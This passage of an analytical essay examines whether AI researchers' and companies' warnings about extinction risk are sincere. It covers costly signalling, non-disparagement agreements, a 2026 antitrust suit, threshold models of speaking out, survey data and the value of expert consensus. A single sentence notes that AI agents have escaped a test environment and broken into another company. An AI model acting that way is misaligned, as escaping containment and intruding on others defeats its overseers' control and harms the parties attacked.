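The history of the idea is evidence against Seymour's version, which is about motives. In the early 1970s, when there were no AI companies to promote, about half of the computer scientists who answered a question about machines taking over did not consider the risk negligible. Shane Legg wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He co-founded DeepMind two years later. In 2011, when few people had heard of the company, he was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, and he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, Amodei said he could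 see no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity.

Russell has spent his career at a university, and Bengio has spent most of his at one. Both have warned as strongly as anyone at the companies, although their warnings have brought them fame and, in Bengio's case, donations.

Leaders at many of the companies that have made the most money from AI have dismissed its danger. Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while its head, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Zuckerberg called it "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. That so few of the richest companies talked about extinction suggests that such talk was not a good way to raise money. But they had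 other products to sell, and a young company with only a model might need a more dramatic story.

None of this refutes Serazio's version, which is about effects, and there is some evidence for it. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts about Anthropic in the week of Coxon's resignation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the threat could help the company, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also thought a company would want this kind of attention before selling shares. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some of his peers feared the talk of doom might prompt the White House to take a stake in the company. Naveen Sarma of S&P said the question of AI ending civilisation did not come up in his meetings.

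These are a few opinions, and nobody has measured what a warning does to a company's value. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs, and the advertisements he describes promote using AI to organise a book club or help with a eulogy. Companies evidently prefer to make the technology look friendly when they advertise to consumers. The commercials make it hard to believe that fear is the industry's main sales technique, although investors are a different audience.

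AI companies would probably discourage warnings that drove away customers or investors, but the warnings so far don't seem to have driven many away. This could explain why Anthropic lets employees talk about extinction, even if they believe what they say.

### What employees could say

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company restricting speech about its own conduct. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anybody who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

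Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former employees from the agreement. Piper found Altman's signature on corporate documents that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back, so either he had signed them without reading carefully or his first account was wrong.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, as long as people believed it. When a researcher left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether the researcher had no complaints or had signed an agreement not to voice them. The silence of former employees in those years is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

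In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anybody except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They thought whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

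The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. They also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risk after other channels had failed. Companies can fairly object to that last demand, because an employee could sincerely misjudge a risk and publish details that help criminals or competitors. The signatories allowed for this by saying that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but people can disagree about what is necessary.

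In 2026, 24% of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, compared with 46% for the 2024 letter. The 2024 group had only 13 people, so the percentages mean little by themselves. But one would expect a drop, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter, while the 2024 letter was a complaint about employers. California's SB 53 had also given some employees legal protection by then. Part of the increase in warnings from inside the companies may therefore have come from employees facing less risk when they gave them.

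### What a warning costs the person who gives it

A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because someone who did not mean it would lose more than they gained from it. Suppose that anyone who issues a warning gains *b*, in attention or a higher share price, and loses *c*. Someone who believes the warning also gains *v*, the value they place on perhaps preventing a disaster. An insincere person speaks only if *b* is greater than *c*, while a sincere person speaks if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. The warning therefore distinguishes the two only when *c* is between *b* and *b* + *v*. If an executive loses nothing by issuing a warning and might raise the share price, outsiders can learn very little from it, even if the executive believes it.

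Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is some evidence of his sincerity, because he stopped being paid by a company he might want to criticise. Giving up the salary was fairly weak evidence, since he was 75 and Google had paid $44 million ten years earlier for the small company he owned with two students. He risked more of his reputation than his money when he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, an uncomfortable thing to say for somebody famous for that work. Saying it also made him far better known, so it is hard to judge whether he lost or gained overall.

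Coxon gave up more, because he left Anthropic after four months and its employees must stay for six before they can keep any of their shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so if talk of doom raises valuations, as Singh suggested, he could profit a little from his own warning.

The best argument for Coxon's sincerity is that he left two months before he could have collected his shares. A cynic would have waited for them and then published the same post, with a stake in both companies. Coxon may have had private reasons to leave early, and somebody with his experience could easily find another well-paid job if he changed his mind about the industry, but his choice is hard to explain as marketing. Axios points out that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years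 of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement because he wanted to keep his right to speak. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take anybody's shares, so he kept his.

These sacrifices are evidence about what the three men believe, and they rule out the simplest form of the charge that their warnings were marketing. They don't help answer the harder question of whether AI will kill anybody, because people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

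Companies have rarely given up much to show that their warnings are sincere. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that both companies published papers in June 2026 calling for a global slowdown, and that in the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. A company could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to stop alone, so the apparent hypocrisy may not be real. Outsiders can't tell such a company from one with no wish to slow down until one of them gives something up for the sake of a slowdown.

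### The antitrust suit of September 2026

Calling for a joint slowdown became riskier on 18 September 2026, when four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying US subscribers, allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would leave customers with worse products for their money.

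The subscribers' main evidence is what the companies' leaders said in public. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together and put more work into safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied in agreement the same day. The subscribers also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as a sign that the coordination began in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Researchers signed that letter to influence governments, but the subscribers used it in court against the researchers' employers.

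The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. American antitrust law makes the same distinction. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell but generally protects their joint requests to the government. Judges also usually want more than similar behaviour as proof of an agreement. "Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the government, so it should be fairly safe legally. Four company leaders who publicly agree with one another about the pace of their product development are in a weaker position, although saying that a slowdown would be good is not the same as agreeing to one.

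Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. On 15 September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

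Ferguson's suspicion has some precedent. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether competing AI companies should get special protection if they agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, and one said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to accept public safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. By the same reasoning, AI companies could not defend a pact to slow down merely by showing that fast development is dangerous.

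Many of the experts wanted guidance from the authorities. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Until companies have such guidance, a cautious lawyer would probably advise an executive who wants a slowdown to address the government and avoid replying to competitors. Employees who speak for themselves face much less legal risk, but their employers now have a reason to worry about the next joint letter from staff at several companies.

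## How researchers' beliefs about one another affected what they said

Researchers also have to get along with the colleagues who review their papers, write their references and sit on hiring committees. In 2015 Russell reported that senior people who had never sounded worried in public were worried in private. If many researchers kept quiet because each expected the others to disagree, the public message could have changed as soon as they learned what their colleagues thought, without any new evidence about AI.

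Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early example from American colleges. Around 1930, most white fraternity members told the psychologist Daniel Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

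Such a mistake can sustain itself, because people infer what others think from what they say and do. If everyone who privately dislikes a rule still obeys it, each of them sees the others obeying, assumes they approve, and keeps obeying too. Similarly, when a lecturer asks for questions, confused students keep their hands down for fear of looking stupid, and each concludes that everybody else understands because no one else has raised a hand.

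In a group as large as a scientific field, people also judge opinion by the most visible members, whose views may be unusual. Students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their fellow students were because the most liberal people on campus were also the most outspoken. AI researchers in 2015 could easily have overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were, since journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics.

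Worried researchers may keep quiet because they correctly believe that most of their colleagues disagree, so silence alone doesn't show that researchers have misjudged one another's views.

### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled how people's reactions to one another can suddenly change what a group does. His main example was a riot, but the model fits any choice that becomes safer as more people make it, such as voicing an unpopular worry. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will.

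Suppose a field has 100 worried researchers. The first has a threshold of 0 and will speak alone, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, whose threshold is 99. After the first researcher speaks, the second does too, then the third, until all 100 have spoken.

If the second researcher's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the process stops with one speaker. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the changed one as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

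*F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* has spoken by one round, *F*(*r*) will have spoken by the next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The table applies this rule to five groups of 100 people. In the last two, thresholds follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation measures how widely they spread around the average.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | People who end up speaking |
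|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but with the 1 raised to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everybody at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation of 12 | 25 | About 4 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation of 13 | 25 | 100 |

The third group comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Every member is much more eager to speak than the average member of the first group, but none of them will speak first, so they all stay silent and a newspaper reader would conclude that they had nothing to say.

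Real people are less predictable than this, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of speaking, 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))), where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the group who have already spoken, and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of speaking in any round after one person in 100 has spoken. A gap in the thresholds rarely stops the process, which can start even if nobody has a threshold of 0. So Granovetter's example exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with his central point, that what a group does may not match what its members want.

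Some experimental evidence suggests that one person can matter. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes experiments in which a committed minority tried to change the behaviour of a whole group. In one case, adding one person turned a minority with no converts into a successful one. Members of a minority of 22% or 23% would think they were failing, even though they were close to succeeding.

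A sudden wave of public statements can therefore happen without a sudden change of belief. In the first group of 100, every researcher was as worried before anybody spoke as afterwards. The model also works if researchers know one another's opinions. A researcher may know that colleagues are worried and still want company before telling a reporter, because it is harder to ridicule a hundred people than one.

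### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

The best evidence on whether AI researchers misjudged one another is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which a team from New York University and other institutions ran in May and June 2022. Researchers in natural language processing responded to about 30 statements and also guessed their colleagues' answers.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports on a survey aimed at people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP conferences and journals in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this condition, about 5% of the 6,323 people eligible. The results cover only those 327.

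The team recruited respondents by emailing members of the field's main association, handing out flyers and stickers at a conference, and advertising on Twitter, so the sample wasn't random. Of the respondents, 37% heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% were American, compared with 35% of the association's members. The reliance on Twitter matters less than in an ordinary poll, because researchers formed much of their impression of one another there, but people who avoided Twitter may have guessed differently.

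| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field concentrates too much on test scores | 65% | 88% |
| The field should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
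| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Governments should regulate language technology | 35% | 41% |

In the survey, researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling. They thought nearly half the field believed that existing techniques and enough computing power would be sufficient, but only about one in six did. Their guesses about colleagues' views on AGI were almost exactly right, so the survey gives little support to the idea of a hidden majority worried about AGI.

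The mistake about scaling also fits poorly with that theory. People who doubted that bigger models were enough would have felt outnumbered, which might have discouraged them from criticizing hype. But the mistake gave people who feared AI no obvious reason to hide their fear.

People who don't know an answer tend to guess near the middle, which could explain why respondents overestimated rare opinions and underestimated common ones in the first three rows. It could also make their guesses about AGI look better informed than they were, since someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% would have been only eight points off on whether AGI should be a priority. The average guess of 37% for catastrophe is better evidence that respondents were informed, because it is further from the middle.

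Many guesses can be wrong even when the average is accurate. On regulation, the average guess was only six points off, but 31% of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. The few respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors.

Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong a phrase for the catastrophe question and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data and the design. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by a member of the team, adds that respondents pictured very different events, including software failures that led to the launch of weapons. One reader of the summary pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and anything short of impossible to another.

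Not all of the 36% feared a takeover by AI, and the survey had no question about extinction. Among respondents who expected language research to do more good than harm in future, 32% also thought such a catastrophe was plausible. The 36% were still a large share of the field, and some of them may have been reluctant to state their view in public. If so, it was probably because they knew they were in a minority.

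### Krueger's account of the stigma

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He was already worried about superintelligence when he went to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts had good reasons not to be worried, but he found that nobody was really thinking about it.

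Russell had co-written the standard textbook and had a secure job, but Krueger recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning took over. In Granovetter's example, every speaker has the same influence. But if deep learning researchers were waiting for someone from their own part of the field to speak out, Russell's warnings did little to reassure them, whereas warnings from Hinton or Bengio could have made a great difference.

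Krueger recalls that by about 2016, open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would tell him that was cool and describe their own research. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their own problems. He felt they were treating him like a cult member.

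Krueger's conversations fit badly with the idea that many researchers were hiding their fears. Researchers who were secretly worried could have said so at little risk in a private chat with someone who had just admitted the same worry, but the people Krueger met did not. Most of them seem to have been uninterested. This fits the ESPAI answers, which suggest that most researchers did not treat extinction as an overriding concern.

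Stigma could still have discouraged people from thinking about the subject. A student who expects colleagues to laugh at a question has little reason to spend a year on it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in 2025 that the argument for doom sounds so much like science fiction that many "entirely reasonable researchers" also dismiss risks that don't sound like science fiction at all. People who dismiss a subject for this reason would also report little concern in an anonymous survey, so comparing private and public opinion would not reveal this effect of stigma.

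Krueger has a stake in the debate. He had a role in the 2023 extinction statement, according to the podcast For Humanity, and has since founded a non-profit to campaign on the issue. He is also recalling, years later, conversations with the people he happened to meet. His account of those conversations is more convincing than his remark about careers, because it does little to help his case. He names nobody who lost a job or a grant for talking about extinction, though people who kept quiet to protect their careers would not have suffered such losses.

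### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

From about 2016, colleagues also began to infer which group a researcher belonged to from their opinion about extinction. Schneier on Security (2023) observes that the camps avoid one another's vocabulary. One describes the dangers of AI in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics or integrity, and others in terms of security or economics. The essay calls the people who fear extinction "the Doomsayers", a name few of them would choose.

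Researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with existential risk have each complained that the other group overlooks the real problem. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, Margaret Mitchell said that he was "skipping over all of those things", meaning harms such as discrimination, "to worry about something farther off" (Fortune, 2023). Hinton told CNN that week that the concerns of Google's earlier critics were less existentially serious than his own. Google had fired Mitchell two years before, while Hinton stayed, so the two probably disagreed about more than which danger was larger.

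Krueger, who is on the safety side, blames the split on critics who assumed that attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. This explanation leaves out the critics' own reasons, one of which was that companies building AI were among the loudest in warning about it. One critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* dismissed the extinction statement as "self-serving hype".

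When an opinion identifies a researcher with one camp, people who hold views from both camps have more reason to keep some of them quiet. A researcher who studies biased hiring software and also fears losing control of AI may not mention the second worry, so as not to sound like an ally of the companies she criticises. A safety researcher who thinks talk of extinction helps those companies has a similar reason to say nothing. The Metasurvey team warned that even anonymous answers may be partly "signaling behavior", in which people agree with a statement because they recognise it as their own camp's.

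A researcher could belong to both groups. According to Fortune, Bengio had talked for years about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs before he warned of extinction. The Metasurvey also suggests that ordinary researchers were less divided than the best-known ones. It found that people who considered AGI important were also somewhat more likely to worry about misuse and about the energy used to train large models, one of the main complaints in the "stochastic parrots" paper.

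In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 46% of women and 53% of respondents from underrepresented minorities agreed that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war, compared with 36% overall. This doesn't fit the stereotype of who finds a catastrophe plausible either. Mitchell had called it a privilege to ignore present harms, but the paper suggests that these groups may have agreed more often because AI has disproportionately harmed them. If so, concern about present harms made people more worried about a catastrophe.

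These links were weak, and the survey ended before the public arguments of 2023, which may have hardened opinion. Studies of prisons suggest one way that could happen. Guards and inmates each overestimated how hostile their own peers were to the other side, and researchers traced this to hardliners who had appointed themselves spokesmen. Something similar may be true of the two camps in AI, but testing this would require a survey that asks members of each camp to guess their peers' views.

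### Whether the statements of 2023 fit the model

The organisers of the extinction statement wanted to make concern easier to voice, so it looks like an attempt to lower people's thresholds for speaking out. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

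The order of events also fits Granovetter's model. He thought teachers without tenure would want to see more colleagues on strike before they joined in. Russell and Bengio, both at universities, signed the pause letter in March. Hinton spoke out fully in May, after he had left Google. The organisers of the extinction statement first showed it to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. The names on the statement were also published together, so nobody had to take a public position alone.

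The timing also suggests that researchers spoke up partly because of what others did. Five weeks after the release of GPT-4, *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) was still asking why more experts weren't "weighing in". Less than six weeks later, more than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed the extinction statement. There was no advance comparable to GPT-4 in between, but Hinton left Google and the organisers asked people to sign.

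Simpler explanations are also possible. More than a thousand people had already signed the pause letter when Krueger wrote. Researchers may also have needed a few weeks with GPT-4 to change their minds, and their statements would have come close together even if each had been persuaded separately. Company employees may have signed after Hinton because their chief executives were signing, which made it safe whatever their colleagues thought. Hendrycks's claim about a misconception is also hard to reconcile with the Metasurvey, in which researchers guessed, to within a percentage point, the share of researchers who found a catastrophe plausible, although the survey covered a broader group than the people he had in mind.

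The model is also hard to test, because nobody measured researchers' thresholds in advance and one can explain almost any sequence of signatures afterwards by choosing thresholds that fit. Testing it would require evidence about what each person knew when they signed.

The Center for AI Safety may have some of that evidence. Its records of confirming each signature probably show when people agreed to sign, and perhaps which names they had already seen. If the model is right, people who hesitated should have signed after seeing names they respected, and should already have held the same opinion for some time. Dated emails or old anonymous survey answers could confirm that they held it earlier, if their writers gave permission. The organisers would also need to ask people who declined whether more names would have persuaded them to sign.

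An experiment would be more convincing. Economists ran one in Saudi Arabia, where most young married men privately accepted women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. They told a random half of the men in their study the true figure, and those men were more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. A survey team could tell a random half of AI researchers how many of their colleagues see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, then ask everyone whether they would sign a public warning. If the informed half were more willing to sign than the others, beliefs about colleagues must have been holding some of them back.

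Such an experiment would measure researchers as they are now. Since 2023 they have read lists of signatories and headlines about the surveys, so they probably know much more about one another's opinions than they did in 2015.

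## What agreement among experts is worth as evidence

Researchers who know one another's opinions can copy them. This matters to outsiders who treat agreement among researchers as evidence about AI, because agreement among ten people who reached a conclusion separately is better evidence for it than agreement among ten who took it from the same colleague.

The basic case for deferring to experts is that most people have nothing better to go on. Someone who can't calculate orbits does well to believe an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. When experts disagree, siding with the majority seems sensible, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result, now called his jury theorem, that supports doing so under certain conditions. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and each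 member is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, about 61 of them vote correctly on average. The number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A large majority is therefore reassuring only if its members are better than chance at the question they are answering.

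### Shared training and shared information

If Condorcet's conditions, which include independent votes, held for AI researchers, a majority of the 2,778 people who answered the 2023 ESPAI would almost certainly be right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. People who answer an anonymous survey can't influence one another's answers, but they have read the same papers, learned the same methods and watched the same product launches, so if that shared evidence is misleading, it misleads them all.

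If the evidence is good on four questions out of five and misleading on the fifth, each of the 101 judges might be right 70% of the time on the first four and 20% of the time on the fifth. Each judge would still be right 60% of the time overall. But the majority would almost always be right about the first four and wrong about the fifth, so it would be right 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more judges would not raise that figure.

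For numerical estimates, such as the probability of a catastrophe, there is a simple formula for the damage. If the errors of *n* people are equally spread out, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how far an average tends to miss. If one person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* people whose errors have correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, and the average of *m* people with independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. The table applies it to the 2023 survey and to the 29 highly cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom.

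| Correlation between errors | 29 people are worth | 2,778 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real correlation for predictions about extinction, because that would require knowing how wrong each person was. But if the correlation ρ is above zero, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent people. At 0.2, going from 29 respondents to 2,778 adds less than one independent opinion. The larger survey is still a much better measure of what researchers think, but it adds little evidence that they are right.

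*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* isn't just a warning against relying on numbers, since it also offers a way to improve on them.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites Hogarth (1978), who showed that a panel of less expert but independent judges can be more accurate than a more expert panel whose errors are correlated. A government that wanted a better estimate of AI risk might therefore learn more from adding a few security specialists, economists and historians of technology than from adding another thousand conference authors, provided the newcomers knew enough to do better than chance.

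The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) explains when a second expert's agreement adds evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement is no further evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. The same is true of a follower who copies the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the follower is just as likely to copy a mistake as a truth. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong, perhaps because they ran their own experiment or looked hard for holes in the first expert's reasoning.

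By this standard, a researcher who came to fear extinction only because Hinton did adds no evidence beyond Hinton's own opinion. A researcher who had long been worried for separate reasons, but was waiting for others to speak up before signing anything, still adds some, because Hinton affected only when that person spoke. A list of signatures doesn't show which signers belong to which group.

Zach Barnett, also a philosopher, asks whether outsiders should have expected the agreement. If they could have predicted it with certainty, he argues, the shared belief of twenty experts is worth only as much as the belief of one. People who attend a summit on existential risk are likely to agree that the risk is substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about so much with several of the people behind "AI 2027" that their agreement that nobody has solved alignment is more informative.

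Experts can also agree in public for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

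Miller argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Shared knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when the experts use the same concepts and standards of evidence, when varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and when the experts are socially diverse. The 2023 extinction statement falls well short on shared concepts, because its signatories could have had very different dangers in mind. The evidence for it was also fairly narrow at the time, although AI agents have since escaped a test environment and broken into another company. Researchers have no consensus about how large the danger is. They come closer to consensus on the narrower claim that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI reliably do what its developers intend.

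### What machine learning researchers are expert in

Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. A person can therefore be an expert on one question and a layperson on another, and public statements about AI often combine several kinds of question.

Machine learning researchers know most about current systems. They can explain how a model learns and design repeatable tests of what it gets wrong. Even this knowledge goes out of date quickly, as it did for researchers who kept citing the failures of old language models.

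Forecasting future systems is harder than explaining how a current model works. Researchers know about technical obstacles that outsiders don't, but they have often misjudged how long those obstacles would take to overcome, as they did with the Olympiad gold medal. Their forecasts deserve some weight, but much less than their explanations.

Training neural networks does not teach researchers how society will respond to AI, including how hospitals buy software, whether rival governments can keep an agreement, or how quickly a company would shut down a profitable system that had started to misbehave. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong largely for social and institutional reasons like these.

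Estimating extinction risk requires judging whether dangerous AI is possible, when it might arrive, what it would do, and whether people would stop it in time. No profession trains people to judge all four. That is a reason to give machine learning researchers less authority on extinction than on language models, but it doesn't make anyone else the expert. An economist, for example, may know more about how companies behave under competition without knowing whether alignment is difficult.

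Goldman also describes a weaker sense of expertise, in which a person knows the evidence and arguments in a debate but may be wrong about the answer. Many AI researchers seem to lack even this weaker expertise on catastrophic risk. Most respondents to Field's survey, for example, knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Safety researchers do know the arguments, but many chose the work because they found those arguments convincing. So there may be no large group both well informed about the debate and neutral about its outcome.

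One way for laypeople to judge experts is by their track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a layperson has. In 2000 an ordinary person could not check a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Similarly, people who know no machine learning can now check who expected AI to stay bad at competition mathematics. A researcher with a good record deserves more trust about the next test. This method is much less suitable for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can score them in time to use them, and the 2022 tournament gave little reason to rely on short-term accuracy instead.

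Laypeople can also look at experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because asking more of its members won't reveal it. In the University College London survey, O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. They may have been defending their industry or may have known the technology better.

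### Whether the people closest to a technology are the most certain

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), drawing on 140 interviews with engineers, military officers and defence officials. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues from several pieces of research that those closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed, who use or promote it without producing the underlying knowledge. Uncertainty rises again among people further away, including the technology's opponents. The trough in the title is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

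Engineers are often less confident in a technology than managers or customers are, probably because they remember which tests failed and what assumptions lay behind the ones that passed, while managers and customers see a summary. If AI follows the same pattern, great confidence from executives, investors and commentators deserves caution, whether they say that AI is safe or that it will certainly kill everyone.

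O'Donovan and colleagues think AI does follow MacKenzie's pattern. They conclude that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their survey supports this only weakly. They found that researchers had many different worries, but a group can disagree widely even if each member is completely sure. They also mostly compared researchers with the general public, who are much more than one step removed. Asked whether companies need permission to train AI on published work, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. MacKenzie's pattern allows for an uncertain public, but testing it would require comparing researchers with the people in the middle, such as managers who buy AI or executives who sell it.

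Being close to a technology doesn't always help people see its faults either. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, and the same difficulty arises in AI. A professor who publishes on language models may never have seen the unreleased systems that a company's engineers work with every day, while those engineers may know little about what happens when a hospital installs a language model.

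### Reading a warning or a silence

A public warning is direct evidence of what the speaker believes, and only indirect evidence about AI. A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much to infer from the warning. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40% of researchers are privately worried about a catastrophe, 30% of the worried say so in public, and 5% of the unworried also issue warnings, perhaps to get attention or funding.

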